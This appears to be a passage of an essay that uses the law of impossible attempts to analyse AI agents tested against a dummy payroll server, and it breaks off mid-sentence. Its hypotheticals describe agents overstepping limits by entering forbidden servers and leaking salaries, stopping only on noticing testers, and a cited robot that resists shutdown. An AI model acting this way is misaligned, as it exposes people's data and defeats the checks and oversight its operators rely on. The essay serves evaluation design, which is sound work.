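Pyare Shivpuri's appeal reached the House of Lords within a year. On a visit to India he had met a man named Desai, who offered him £1,000 to receive a suitcase of drugs in England and distribute them. A courier delivered the suitcase to him in Cambridge. On 30 November 1982 he went to Southall station to pass on a package from it, and officers arrested him and the man he had come to meet. At his flat he produced the suitcase and the remaining packages. He confessed and said he had believed the packages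 held heroin or cannabis. Scientists found that the powder was snuff or some similar harmless vegetable matter.

A jury convicted him of attempting to deal with and to harbour illegally imported drugs. At trial he said he had tested the powder himself, before and after it entered the country, and knew it was harmless. If the jury had believed him, he would have been acquitted, because his conduct was criminal only if he thought the powder was an illegal drug. The evidence that he thought so came largely from his own admissions.

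His belief also determined how serious the crime was. Someone who really smuggles goods need only know that they are prohibited, because the law can classify the goods by what they are. Snuff belongs to no prohibited class, so his offence could be classified only by what he thought the substance was. The maximum sentence at the time was 14 years for heroin or cannabis, five for the least serious class of drugs and two for other prohibited goods. Lord Bridge therefore accepted that the trial judge had made a technical error in telling the jury that a belief in "some other prohibited drug" would do, but the error did no harm because nobody had mentioned any drug except heroin and cannabis. A dummy payroll server raises the same difficulty, since it holds nothing real and the seriousness of an attempt on it depends on what the agent thought was there.

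Lord Bridge had written one of the two majority speeches in Mrs Ryan's case, but he began by reading the Act afresh, without regard to that decision. He asked whether Shivpuri had intended to receive and pass on packages of heroin or cannabis that he knew had been smuggled in from India. Plainly he had. He then asked whether Shivpuri had done something more than merely preparatory. Shivpuri had taken in the packages, kept them, and gone to the station to hand one over. These acts went well beyond preparing for the crime he had in mind, but they could not go beyond preparing for the actual crime, which was impossible because there were no drugs.

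The outcome therefore depended on whether the act must approach the crime the defendant has in mind or a crime that is actually possible. Lord Reid had assumed in 1973 that the crime must be possible. Lord Bridge held that the Act rules out this reading, because otherwise nobody could be guilty of attempting an impossible crime, and subsection (2) would contradict subsection (1). So it is enough that the act goes beyond preparation for the offence the person intends.

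He then went back to *Anderton v Ryan* and looked for a principle that would separate punishable impossible attempts from innocent ones, but admitted that he could not find one. Every failed attempt, whatever the reason for its failure, ends without the intended offence, so in the eyes of the criminal law it is "objectively innocent". Only the intention can turn the conduct into a crime, so a test that leaves out intention cannot distinguish one failed attempt from another.

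In Lord Bridge's first illustration, A puts his hand into B's pocket. If he means to steal, he has committed an attempt, even if the pocket is empty. If he does not, he has committed no crime. In the second, A plunges a knife into a bolster, a long pillow, lying in a bed. The bolster is A's own, so there is no question of criminal damage. If A mistakes it for his enemy and means to kill him, he has attempted murder. If he knows it is a bolster, he has done nothing wrong. In each illustration, A's movements are the same whether or not he is guilty. This refuted the contrast Lord Bridge had drawn a year earlier, when he called the pickpocket's hand a guilty act.

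The argument defeats the test the court had used, which asked whether the act was innocent apart from the actor's state of mind. It is weaker against an objectivist test that asks whether the act was dangerous or looked wrong to an observer. A stranger who saw a man stab a bolster in a bed, taking it for a person, would run for help, and would see nothing wrong in a woman buying a video recorder, so such a test could still distinguish the two cases. But it would judge cases by appearance. Two men meeting outside a station with a shoulder bag look ordinary, even though Shivpuri had gone there to deliver what he thought were drugs. In any case, the Act does not require the conduct to look criminal.

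### Why the court overruled itself

The judges could have acquitted Mrs Ryan and still convicted Shivpuri if they had found a real difference between the cases. Counsel had suggested that the cases differed in what Lord Bridge called the "dominant intention". On this view, Mrs Ryan mainly wanted to buy a cheap recorder, and her belief that it was stolen was incidental, whereas Shivpuri mainly wanted to receive and distribute illegal drugs.

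Lord Bridge found the argument attractive but rejected it for two reasons. First, he could not see how a judge would explain to a jury which of a defendant's intentions was dominant. Second, subsection (3) required the court to imagine that the recorder really was stolen. If it had been, and Mrs Ryan had known, it would have been no defence to say that she really wanted a bargain. She would have intended to handle stolen goods in the imagined case, so the Act treated her as having that intention in the real one.

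In 1966 the House of Lords had announced in a Practice Statement that it could depart from its own precedents, and Lord Bridge used this power to overrule the earlier decision. Although the decision was recent, he thought a serious error that distorts the law was better corrected early. He could not see how anyone could have relied on the decision to act innocently, since it protected only people who thought they were committing a crime. Following it would also amount to declaring that Parliament had left the law where *Haughton v Smith* had put it. He added that if someone later found a valid ground for distinguishing cases like Mrs Ryan's, his opinion would not prevent the court from adopting it.

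Lord Bridge acknowledged Williams's article, which he had read after the argument ended. He said its language was not especially moderate, but that it would be foolish to ignore the force of its criticism. Lord Hailsham, who now sat in Shivpuri's appeal, believed the court had never before overruled such a recent decision. He had regarded his 1973 speech as a plea to Parliament to remove the absurdities from the law of attempts, and he was dismayed that lawyers were still arguing over it after the Act.

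He agreed with the result and with overruling Mrs Ryan's case, but he would have dismissed the appeal even if that case had stood. In his view, Shivpuri's only intention was to defeat the customs authorities, and the £1,000 was his motive rather than part of his intention. Subsections (1) and (2) were therefore enough to convict him without subsection (3). He thought Mrs Ryan intended only to buy a particular recorder at a low price. Her false belief that it was stolen was not part of that intention, so only subsection (3) could make her guilty. Lord Mackay agreed with him on this point, and the other two judges agreed with Lord Bridge.

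The difference could matter to anyone who drafts a rule for AI agents. In one version of the payroll case, an administrator has already given the agent permission to use the server, but the message has not arrived. The agent needs only a figure for an expense report, and a permitted server would do just as well. It resembles Mrs Ryan much more than Shivpuri, so on Lord Hailsham's reasoning a rule against "trying to enter forbidden systems" might not cover it. To cover it, the drafter would need a clause like subsection (3) that judges the agent on the facts as it believed them to be.

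### The cases left to prosecutors

The rule under which Shivpuri was convicted also covers people whom almost nobody wants to punish. The Law Commission said in 1980 that a man who takes his own umbrella, believing it is someone else's and meaning to steal it, is guilty of attempted theft. It said that a person who buys goods so cheaply that he wrongly assumes they are stolen is also guilty of an attempt. It thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to complain about or prosecute either of them. Mrs Ryan's prosecution, on facts very close to the second example, proved it wrong. Lord Bridge still thought the prediction probably held for other extreme cases.

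Williams accepted that the rule covered even a person who tries to kill by voodoo. Hart had counted it a slight advantage of the 1973 decision that it exempted such a person. Williams answered in *The Lords and Impossible Attempts* that the person is simply using inadequate means, which has never excused anybody, and that the law of attempted murder could well be used against voodoo if it became a social menace. He thought a prosecution unlikely. He also mentioned that confining attempts to crimes above a certain seriousness, as Norway does, would narrow the law without relying on anyone's restraint. The 1981 Act goes a small way towards this by leaving out minor offences, but Williams did not think any such limit could go far enough to exclude attempted handling.

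Scotland reached the same rule without a statute. The 1981 Act does not apply there, so five judges of the High Court of Justiciary had to decide the point on principle in *Docherty v. Brown* (1995, reported at 1996 JC 48). The accused had taken possession of tablets he believed were ecstasy, intending to supply them, but they contained no controlled drug. His counsel relied on *Haughton v Smith*. Lord Hope, the senior judge, answered that this confused a completed crime with an attempt. A completed crime needs the forbidden act to happen, whereas an attempt needs only the intention and an act that begins to carry it out, and why it fails does not matter. The judges could find support in older Scottish writing, which had treated firing a gun whose ball had fallen out as a grave attempt to kill, though there was no real danger.

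Lord Hope treated the absurd cases much as the Law Commission had. He said that prosecuting someone whose actions were so misconceived that they put nobody at risk might serve no good purpose, but that this did not affect the principle. On this approach, prosecutors consider danger when deciding whether to bring a charge, whereas objectivists want it to be part of the definition of an attempt.

The arrangement seems to have worked fairly well. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Incitement, Conspiracy and Attempt* also recommended abolishing the impossibility defence. The Commission's secretary said that the English changes had been found to work well in practice, though this is a general impression rather than a count of cases. The Law Commission reviewed the English law again in its *Conspiracy and Attempts* project and reported in 2009. Its recommendations will not be implemented,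 and the three subsections are still in force.

Restraint comes easily partly because the umbrella cases hardly ever come to light. A man who has taken his own umbrella leaves no evidence of theft unless he confesses, and both Mrs Ryan and Shivpuri were in court largely because of what they had admitted. An AI agent often writes out its reasoning, and developers can search that record, so they could regularly find an agent opening a folder it is allowed to use after noting that it believes the folder is off limits. A behavioral red line has a fixed response and no prosecutor to let such a case go, so anyone who borrows the English rule would have to decide in advance how to handle these cases.

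## The Model Penal Code's test and the case against it

American reformers wrote a facts-as-believed test almost two decades before Parliament did. The American Law Institute completed its Model Penal Code in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many state legislatures drew on it when they rewrote their criminal law, and its definition of attempt did much to end the impossibility defence in the United States. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Hasnas (2002) counted thirty-seven states that had abolished the defence, which he thought was worth keeping.

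### Three routes to an attempt

Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires the same state of mind as the completed crime, and a person can commit one in any of three ways.

Paragraph (a) covers a person who has done the forbidden act but is wrong about the circumstances. He is guilty of an attempt when his conduct "would constitute the crime" if the "attendant circumstances were as he believes them to be". Attendant circumstances are facts that the definition of a crime requires besides the person's act and its results. In the crime of receiving stolen goods, the act is taking the goods, and the attendant circumstance is that they are stolen. A man who buys a bicycle he wrongly believes is stolen is therefore guilty of an attempt.

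Paragraph (b) applies to crimes that require a result, such as a death. It covers a person who acts in order to cause the result, or who believes that his act will cause it "without further conduct on his part". A poisoner who stirs in sugar instead of poison by mistake is covered, because he has nothing left to do but wait. So is a warehouse owner who starts a fire for the insurance money, sure that the watchman asleep inside will die. If the fire goes out, the owner has attempted murder, even if he would have been glad for the watchman to escape. The drafters thought it right to treat a person as attempting any result he actually believes he will produce, whether or not he wants it, according to *State v. Collins*, a comment in the Ohio State Law Journal (1990) that quotes their official commentary.

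Paragraph (c) covers a person who still has more to do. He is guilty if he has taken "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime, again judged by the circumstances as he believes them to be. A burglar who climbs through a window to steal a ring that is really at the bank has taken such a step. The step must also be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", so the conduct itself has to be good evidence of what he meant to do. The Code lists conduct that can qualify, such as lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, or carrying tools that have no lawful use in the circumstances.

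A simulated payroll server could give rise to all three kinds of attempt. An agent that opens a file of invented salaries, believing them real, does what would amount to reading confidential records if the salaries were real. An agent that sends the file to an outside address believes it has exposed people's pay, though the testers have arranged for the address to lead nowhere. An agent that obtains a password for the server and is stopped before using it has taken a step towards getting in. Because scouting can count as such a step, the Code may also cover an agent's conduct earlier than the English test of "more than merely preparatory" does. But just looking up where the server is would rarely be strong evidence of a plan to enter it, since an agent might do the same in order to stay away.

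The Code also gives a defence to someone who would be guilty under paragraph (b) or (c) but gives up the crime completely and voluntarily. Justice Turner and Lord Hailsham, by contrast, thought a change of mind came too late once a person had gone far enough to make an attempt. Under the Code, giving up is not voluntary if the person stops because new circumstances have made detection more likely, and it is not complete if the person is only waiting for a better moment. An agent would therefore have a defence if it turned back because it remembered its instructions, but not if it turned back because it had noticed the testers watching.

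### What the test removes and what it leaves

Hasnas retells a classroom story about two hunters, Laura and Frank, who object to environmental laws and go deer hunting on 31 October to defy them. The season runs until the end of October, so the hunt is legal. Laura thinks the season ended on 15 October. Frank knows the season's dates but has just flown back from Japan and thinks it is already 1 November. They meet a ranger and proudly confess. Frank is guilty of attempting to hunt out of season, because hunting would have been a crime on the date he believed it was. Laura has committed no crime, because she knew the date and was mistaken only about the law.

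Under the test, factual and hybrid impossibility, as in the cases of the empty pocket and the recovered goods, are no defense, because the court judges the defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. Pure legal impossibility is still a complete defense. The drafters explained that a person is not guilty if what he wants would not be a crime even "according to his beliefs as to facts and legal relationships", however firmly he thinks it is one.

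The reference to legal relationships matters because a person can be mistaken about the law without being mistaken about what is criminal. Suppose a woman misreads her uncle's will and concludes that he left a painting to her cousin, when he left it to her. She secretly takes it from her uncle's house. She understands the law of theft and is wrong only about who owns the painting. On the drafters' explanation she has attempted theft, much as Levy would convict the colour-blind hunter who misread the flag.

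The test also covers inherently impossible attempts. One of Hasnas's characters, a voodoo practitioner named Jean-Claude, drives a needle through a doll made to look like a man he wants to kill. He believes he has done all he needs to do, so he satisfies paragraph (b). The drafters left cases like his to a separate section on grading and dismissal instead of excusing them in the definition of attempt.

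### Jaffe's cloth and Henley's chains

The drafters wanted to reverse decisions that had acquitted people who bought goods they wrongly believed were stolen. The leading one was the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Jaffe* (1906), in which police let a thief deliver recovered cloth to his usual buyer, Samuel Jaffe. According to the one dissenting judge, Jaffe had repeatedly bought goods that an employee stole from a dry goods firm. He had asked for a particular cloth, and he paid about half its value. The trial court convicted him of an attempt, and an intermediate appeals court upheld the conviction, relying mainly on cases about pickpockets.

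One of those cases was *People v Moran*. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran* relates that a police officer saw Moran put his hand into a woman's pocket and take it out empty, and that the woman then disappeared into the crowd. A jury convicted him. A divided appeal court reversed the conviction because it thought the legislature had not meant to punish an attempt on an empty pocket. The Court of Appeals disagreed, so prosecutors in New York did not have to prove that a pocket had held anything.

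In Jaffe's case the Court of Appeals decided by six votes to one that the pickpocket cases did not apply. A pickpocket who completed the act he intended would have committed theft, but Jaffe did complete the act he intended, buying certain pieces of cloth, and it was not a crime. The court added that the statute punished receiving goods "knowing" that they were stolen, and Jaffe could only believe this, not know it, because it was false. The court compared him with a young man who votes thinking he is 20 and too young, when he is actually over 21. The voter might be as blameworthy as if he had been under age, but he has broken no law.

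The argument about knowledge seems to rule out liability for any attempt, because knowledge is an element of the completed crime and every attempt lacks some such element. *State v. Collins* makes a similar reply to the judgment as a whole, that if liability always required an unlawful act, nobody could ever be liable for an unfinished crime. The argument about what Jaffe meant to do is harder to answer, because it depends on whether one describes his aim as buying that cloth or as buying stolen cloth. When Lord Reid and Lord Hailsham acquitted Smith in 1973, they described his aim in much the same way as the New York judges had described Jaffe's.

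In 1962 a lower New York court criticised the rule in *People v Rollino* and asked the legislature to adopt the Code's definition. The legislature responded in 1965 with section 110.10 of the Penal Law, *Attempt to commit a crime; no defense*. Under this section, if a person's conduct is otherwise an attempt, it is no defence that the crime was "factually or legally impossible of commission", provided that it could have been committed had the circumstances been as the person believed. Neither Jaffe nor the young voter could use impossibility as a defence under this rule. The proviso protects a voter who knows his own age but wrongly thinks that the law requires him to be 25.

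The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had to decide the same question in *Com. v. Henley* (1984), where the police operation was closer to a test than the one in New York. Jaffe's cloth had been stolen before the owners got it back, but in Henley's case the police supplied the goods. They gave an informant five specially coated gold chains and a hidden tape recorder and sent him into Samuel Henley's jewellery shop in Philadelphia. The informant told Henley that the chains were stolen. Henley bought them for $30 and said he would buy more stolen goods in future. A detective listened to the tape and arrested Henley.

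The trial judge stopped the case, accepting that Henley could not attempt to receive stolen goods when the chains belonged to a police operation. The state's Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for trial. Pennsylvania's statute did not copy the Code's wording. Under it, impossibility was no defence where it arose from the accused's "misapprehension of the circumstances", and Henley argued that the legislature had deliberately rejected the Code. The court saw no difference between a misapprehension and a false belief. It thought that the distinction between factual and legal impossibility had produced contradictory and sometimes absurd results, and it read the statute as judging a defendant by "his mental frame of reference alone". Its one example of conduct that remained lawful was a man fishing without a licence where none is needed, believing that he is committing an offence.

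In *State v. Collins* (1988), an Ohio appeals court held that legal impossibility was still a defence in Ohio because the attempt statute did not expressly mention it. A law journal comment named after the case criticised the decision for ignoring the statute's legislative history. New York's drafters had prevented this reading by naming both factual and legal impossibility in their statute.

### Danger as the reason

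The drafters ignored impossibility because they thought the failed offender had shown himself to be dangerous. In a passage that Levy quotes, they wrote that in the cases they wanted to reverse, the actor "went as far as he could" towards a purpose he had clearly demonstrated, so his dangerousness was "plainly manifested". A fact he knew nothing about had prevented the harm, but that was no evidence that he would be harmless next time. Subjectivists also argue that he is as blameworthy as a successful offender. Enker, who doubted their conclusion, stated this argument fairly when he wrote that the mistaken receiver has the same guilty mind as the successful one and, by doing the act, has shown that he is ready to carry out his plan.

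The drafters also had police methods in mind. Many of the defendants whom courts acquitted had dealt with undercover officers, whose presence made the crime impossible. In *United States v Everett* (1983), a federal appeals court said that if impossibility were a defence in such cases, the government would have to supply real drugs or give up on convicting anyone of an attempt. Levy, who wants to bring back part of the impossibility defence, agrees that these defendants should be convicted. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. If a fake target excused any misconduct, testers would have to put a real payroll at risk to get a finding that counted.

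Chief Justice Nix, who wrote separately in Henley's case, thought the danger a defendant posed to society was the only legitimate basis for criminal liability in such cases. He thought the old distinctions had drawn attention away from that danger and toward legal form. In his view, it should not matter whether the crime was factually or legally impossible, because the defendant's state of mind shows the same danger either way.

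This reason is weaker for some people the test catches. Jean-Claude's needle endangers nobody, and whether he is dangerous depends on whether he would turn to a knife when the doll failed. Section 5.05(2) of the Code deals with such cases, and is needed partly because the Code generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime. If the conduct is so inherently unlikely to end in a crime that neither it nor the actor presents a public danger justifying the usual grading, the court can convict of a less serious grade of offence or, in extreme cases, dismiss the prosecution. According to Pocket Law's *Mitigation*, Arkansas has made this idea a defence, which requires that the conduct be inherently unlikely to end in a crime and that neither the conduct nor the defendant present a danger that warrants criminal liability.

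Both versions require a judgment about the actor as well as the act, so a harmless act isn't enough. An agent that enters a dummy server by a method that would open a real one endangers nobody, but it may well be dangerous elsewhere. If the agent only writes in its notes that the server is open, the act can't succeed, and how dangerous the agent is depends on whether the same model would use a better method if it had one. A court must usually judge dangerousness from one act and what it can learn about the person's past, but testers can run the same agent again with a better method available and see what it does.

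German law also starts from the actor's beliefs but makes its exception differently. Under section 22 of the German Criminal Code, a person attempts an offence if he takes steps that will immediately lead to its completion "as envisaged by him". Attempts at serious offences are always punishable, attempts at lesser ones only where the law provides for it, and the court may punish any attempt more leniently than the completed offence. Under section 23(3), if an offender fails "due to gross ignorance" to realise that his attempt could under no circumstances have succeeded, because of the means he chose or the nature of his target, the court may reduce the sentence or impose none.

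The American test is whether anyone is in danger, while the German test, in section 23(3), is how foolish the mistake was. A poisoner who picks up the wrong jar and stirs in sugar has made an ordinary mistake, so section 23(3) does not help him. Someone who believes that a spoonful of sugar is a deadly poison is grossly ignorant, and the court may waive his punishment. The German test would be hard to apply to an AI agent, since a model can answer difficult chemistry questions and still make a mistake about a tool that no human beginner would make. It is more useful for a developer to ask what the agent might do next than how foolish its mistake was.

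### Whether the test punishes thoughts

Objectivists accuse the Code of punishing people for what they think. Spjut reconstructs their argument in *When Is an Attempt to Commit an Impossible Crime a Criminal Act?* (1987). They hold that a legal system should not punish people solely for their thoughts. In their view, someone who takes steps towards an impossible crime has done nothing criminal and has only imagined a crime, so punishing him is punishing a thought. A dissenting judge in *Commonwealth v Johnson*, the case with the voodoo example, said that American criminal law was never meant to punish states of mind unless they led to substantial acts.

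Some courts have come close to accepting this criticism. In *People v Dlugash* (1977), where a man shot somebody he believed to be alive, New York's highest court said that under the Code "what was in the actor's own mind" should be the standard for judging how dangerous he was. But the test still requires action. Jaffe, for example, handed over money, and Henley took the chains. In *People v Camodeca* (1959), a lawyer told a client that he needed money to bribe officials, but the client was already working with the police. The California court held the lawyer guilty of attempted theft. It said that the law does not punish guilty intent alone, but does punish a defendant who acts on that intent and would have committed a crime if not for a fact he did not know.

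The defenders still have to explain what the act contributes. Paying for cloth and buying jewellery are ordinary acts, and only the belief makes them criminal. Spjut thinks the debate confuses whether an effort endangers the interest that the law protects with whether the law should punish it, and he proposes separating the two questions. Every offence restricts somebody's freedom, and he assumes that a restriction is justified only if it benefits somebody else. A law against attempts gives people extra security by forbidding acts that put them at risk. By this measure, it is hard to see who is made safer by forbidding Jaffe to buy cloth that its owners are happy for him to have.

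A subjectivist would answer that convicting Jaffe protects the next shop whose employee steals for him. That protects people from Jaffe himself, whereas Spjut's account is about protecting them from risky acts. Much of the dispute is over whether the criminal law may protect people from a dangerous person when his act posed no risk. Liberal states are cautious about this, because locking people up for what they might do has few natural limits. Developers have much less reason for caution with an AI model, since they routinely change or withdraw a model because of what it might do.

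Yeager (2018), in *Decoding the Impossibility Defense*, thinks that the objectivists' unease persists. He found more than 3,000 criminal cases listed under impossibility in a legal database, about 1,200 of them decided after 1999, although many lawyers regard the topic as merely academic. He writes that people still sense a difference between picking the empty pocket of a passer-by and that of a department-store mannequin, but have no agreed language for explaining it. The Code treats the two cases alike if the thief believed the mannequin was a person.

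Westen's account, in which blame depends on what people fear someone would have done in other circumstances, offers an explanation. People can easily imagine that the passer-by had a wallet, but find it harder to imagine the mannequin as a person. A thief who was truly deceived would have robbed a person just as readily, so the difference should shrink as the mannequin becomes more lifelike. An agent facing a dummy server is closer to the mannequin case than to the empty pocket, and a crude dummy leaves more doubt about whether the agent was deceived.

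### When the act looks innocent

Enker's main worry was proof. His example of Lady Eldon's lace showed that evidence of a guilty mind weakens when the fact that would make the act criminal is missing. The Code's drafters answered that the conduct must corroborate the criminal purpose. Enker pointed out that this requirement applies only to the substantial step in paragraph (c). A person who buys goods he wrongly believes are stolen has done the whole act, so he falls under paragraph (a), which does not require corroboration.

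The drafters may have assumed that doing the forbidden act always corroborates the guilty mind. Enker replied that the act may be a bare physical movement, such as carrying a parcel into the country, and that the missing circumstance is often what would make it suspicious. He compared two defendants. In both cases the only direct evidence that the defendant thought the goods were stolen is a confession or an informer's word, but in one case the goods really were stolen. Most people would be more comfortable convicting the defendant whose goods were stolen. A jury may infer from possession of recently stolen goods that the defendant knew they were stolen, but possession of honest goods doesn't suggest that he thought so.

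Enker feared that without the objective fact, trials would depend on the defendant's reputation, his criminal record and the testimony of accomplices. He also saw the requirement of an unlawful act as a barrier between officials and citizens, because a person who does nothing forbidden should have little need to worry that the police will misjudge his state of mind. His extreme example was a South Dakota statute that made it a crime to possess "anything" with intent to destroy life or property in furtherance of certain political doctrines. Everybody possesses something, so a prosecutor could use the statute against anyone who could be shown to have the wrong intentions.

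Good evidence can answer part of this objection. Henley's conversation was taped, and he had offered to buy more stolen goods, so the prosecution did not depend on an informer's word. Pennsylvania also requires a substantial step for every attempt, even when the person has done the whole act. But Enker was concerned about the rule as well as particular trials, because a rule that lets proof of belief replace the missing fact does so even when that proof is weak.

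The part of the argument about official power mostly does not apply to an AI agent, because a developer who reads an agent's log is not searching a citizen, and the agent has no private life to disturb. The part about proof still applies. An agent's written reasoning can be direct evidence of what it believed, which Lady Eldon never left, but it is more like a confession than an act. An instruction to stay off the server helps with proof, as a duty on the lace would have helped in Lady Eldon's case.

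### Whether there must be a real breach

Hasnas thinks the old judges had drawn a sound distinction but explained it badly. He borrows two terms from J. C. Smith. A consequential circumstance is one the person needs to get what he wants, such as a wallet in the pocket or a bullet in the gun. A pure circumstance affects only whether the law counts the result as a crime. Burglary traditionally had to take place at night, so a man who breaks in at seven in the morning, thinking it is five, is wrong about a pure circumstance. He gets into the house as planned, and he would carry on if someone told him the time.

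On this account the judges were following ordinary English, in which an attempt is an effort that fails. In Moran's case the court observed that many people had attempted to reach the North Pole, although none had succeeded. The pickpocket also tried and failed, so the judges upheld his conviction. Another of Hasnas's characters, Jenny, buys a laptop in the street for $400 and assumes it is stolen. The seller is a former millionaire selling his own belongings to avoid bankruptcy. Jenny wanted a cheap laptop and got one, so it is odd to say that she attempted something and failed. The judges struggled to put this into words and wrote about facts and laws instead, which led later commentators to look for the wrong distinction.

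This test would separate two versions of the payroll case. In the first, an agent needs real salaries but finds invented ones. It has failed, and it would have had no reason to enter if it had known the salaries were invented. In the second, an agent does not know that an administrator has granted it access. It gets the figures it wanted, and knowing about the permission would not have changed what it did. On Hasnas's reading of the old cases, only the first agent made an attempt.

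Lord Bridge's answer to the claim that Mrs Ryan only wanted a bargain also works here. Indifference to the law is no defence to the completed crime, so it's hard to see why it should be a defence to an attempt. Hasnas also argues that the Code's supporters confuse moral with criminal responsibility and that Anglo-American criminal law has a built-in bias towards liberty. The charge of confusion seems to apply more to the claim that Jenny is as wicked as a real receiver than to the drafters' claim that such people are dangerous.

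Enker argues from legality that the legislature should decide what is criminal. A legislature that defines receiving as taking goods that are in fact stolen could have written "goods believed to be stolen" instead. If a court convicts someone like Jaffe of an attempt, it drops a requirement that the legislature chose to include. His example is *People v Teal* (1909), in which the defendant had asked a witness to lie in a divorce case about something that turned out not to matter to the claim. Perjury required a lie on a material point, and New York's highest court reversed her conviction for attempting to procure it. The Code's drafters thought she should have been guilty because she believed the lie would matter. Enker replied that nearly everyone who lies about something immaterial believes the lie will matter, so the law of attempt would punish lies that the definition of perjury had excluded.

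The legislatures of New York and Pennsylvania have since made the decision themselves, so the complaint that judges were making new crimes no longer applies there. Enker's other complaint, that a general rule settles the matter for every crime at once, still does. He thought the objective fact could safely be dropped for some crimes but not others, so the legislature should choose crime by crime. His advice also suits people writing rules for AI agents. They could decide that an attempt on a dummy server counts as much as one on a real server, but that a lie counts only if it is told to a real person.

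Levy bases his own case on the principle of legality. He argues that punishing people for breaking a law nobody told them about is unfair, that people need settled laws to plan their lives, and that clear laws limit the discretion of police, prosecutors, judges and juries. None of these reasons helps Jaffe or Henley much, because both knew that receiving stolen goods was a crime, and Levy would convict them. He objects that the Code abolished legal impossibility along with factual impossibility. But the drafters said expressly that someone who tries to break a law that does not exist is not guilty, and Pennsylvania's court said the same about its fisherman. His criticism therefore applies better to the common slogan that impossibility is no defence than to the Code.

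It is still hard for a subjectivist to explain why Laura goes free when Frank does not, since both set out to defy the law. Chief Justice Nix answered that willingness to do something society permits is not a dangerous disposition, and that the law should not treat willingness to break the law as enough by itself. He admitted that the new distinction was "not beyond question". Larry Alexander, in a passage that Levy quotes, concedes that people who break imaginary laws have shown that they are willing to break laws, but he argues that there is no actual law to charge them under and no punishment prescribed for them. His argument does not rely on danger or blame. A behavioral red line would have the same gap. If an agent defies a rule that it only imagined, no red line describes what it did and no fixed response follows, though its developer may still want to know why it went ahead.

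## When an agent's act in a simulation amounts to an attempt

English law and the Model Penal Code both judge an attempt on the facts as the actor believed them to be. In the payroll case, the most important fact is whether the server holds real pay records. The server may be real or a dummy, and the agent may believe it is either, so the case has four versions. In all four, the agent gets into the server and reads the file.

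| | The server is real | The server is a dummy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes it for real | It reads real salaries, as it meant to: completed exposure | It reads invented salaries that it thinks are real: impossible attempt to expose them |
| The agent takes it for a dummy | It reads real salaries that it thinks are invented: exposure without an attempt | It reads invented salaries, knowing that they are invented: neither exposure nor attempt |

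Only an agent that mistakes a dummy server for a real one makes an impossible attempt. An agent that correctly believes the server is real has either exposed people's pay or, if something blocked it, made an ordinary attempt. An agent that recognises the dummy has not tried to expose anybody's pay, though the log of its actions may match the deceived agent's line for line. It is like the man in Lord Bridge's illustration who stabs a bolster, knowing that it is a bolster. An agent that mistakes a real server for a dummy has not made an attempt either, although it has exposed real people's pay. Whether it should have checked first is a question about recklessness.

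The two agents that believed the server was real did the same thing, and they differed only in which server the testers gave them. This is the main reason to treat entry into the dummy server as evidence of how an agent would act on a live system. It does not apply to an agent that recognized the dummy, because that agent's entry does not show what it would do if it thought the salaries were real.

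The table covers only the exposure of salaries, because the disobedience is complete in all four versions. An agent that recognises the dummy may also have an excuse for disobeying if it concludes that the testers want it to go in. But it can't conclude that merely because the salaries are invented, just as people still have to leave the building in a fire drill even though there is no fire.

An agent may realise that it is being tested and still think that the server is live, and it could be right, since agents under test have got into real systems. The relevant belief is therefore about what the act will do. Thinking "this is probably a test" shows that the agent expects no real effect only if it also thinks that nothing in the test is real.

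### What an agent can believe

All this assumes that an agent can believe a server is real. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a paper about methods for detecting deliberate falsehoods by AI models, describes two ways to understand what such a belief is. It adopts an approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. A stricter view also requires some structure inside the agent that reflects the belief, such as a sentence in an internal language of thought.

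Suppose the payroll agent reads the file, leaves the employees' names out of its expense report and adds a note that the figures are confidential. Someone who assumed that the agent believed the salaries were real could have predicted this, and on Dennett's approach that is a reason to say the agent did believe it. On the stricter view, the note might come from a habit of marking anything with a salary in it as confidential, and nobody could tell whether it did without looking inside the model.

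Dennett's approach suits the present purpose better because a developer wants to know what the agent will do near a live payroll, and attributing a belief that predicts its conduct helps with that, whatever underlies that belief. Juries do something similar when they infer what a defendant thought from what he did. One drawback is that belief becomes a matter of degree, and where the agent's conduct fits both beliefs equally well, there may be no answer as to which one it held.

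### What an agent can intend

An attempt also requires an intention. Under the simplest definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

If the payroll agent were guaranteed its missing figure without entering the server, staying off would be just as good, so the agent entered in order to get the figure. If everybody's pay were guaranteed to leak even if the agent stayed off, it would still lack its figure and would still prefer to enter, so it did not intend the leak. The definition also covers intermediate steps. In an example from the paper, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any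 step whose result was already guaranteed. By the same reasoning, the payroll agent intends to get past whatever protects the server.

Two refinements deal with harder cases. An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, as when it needs both a salary figure and a bank reference from the server. The outcomes then count as intended if they belong to a larger set whose guarantee would make the other action just as good, and no smaller part of that set would do. The final version also confines an intention to the circumstances in which the agent means its action to bring the outcome about, so a lucky result that would have happened anyway does not count. In the formal statement, π is the policy the agent follows, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, π' is some other policy it could have followed, and EU is expected utility, the average value to the agent of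 what follows:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π', with the outcomes Y fixed, in circumstances W, as they would be under π)

The agent intends the outcomes in Y if this holds and would stop holding for any smaller Y or W.

Everything in this formula is calculated in the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model. An agent that believes the server is a dummy therefore cannot intend to expose anybody's pay by entering it, but an agent that mistakes a dummy for a real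 server can. This matches the facts-as-believed test.

The definition is narrower than the law in one respect. Even if the instruction were certain to be broken whatever the agent did, staying off would be no better for the payroll agent, so under the definition it did not intend to break its instruction. Lord Hailsham accepted the same argument about Mrs Ryan, that she intended only to buy a cheap recorder, but Lord Bridge rejected it.

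Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from English and American case law and ends up with a wider definition. An agent directly intends a result by an action if four conditions hold:

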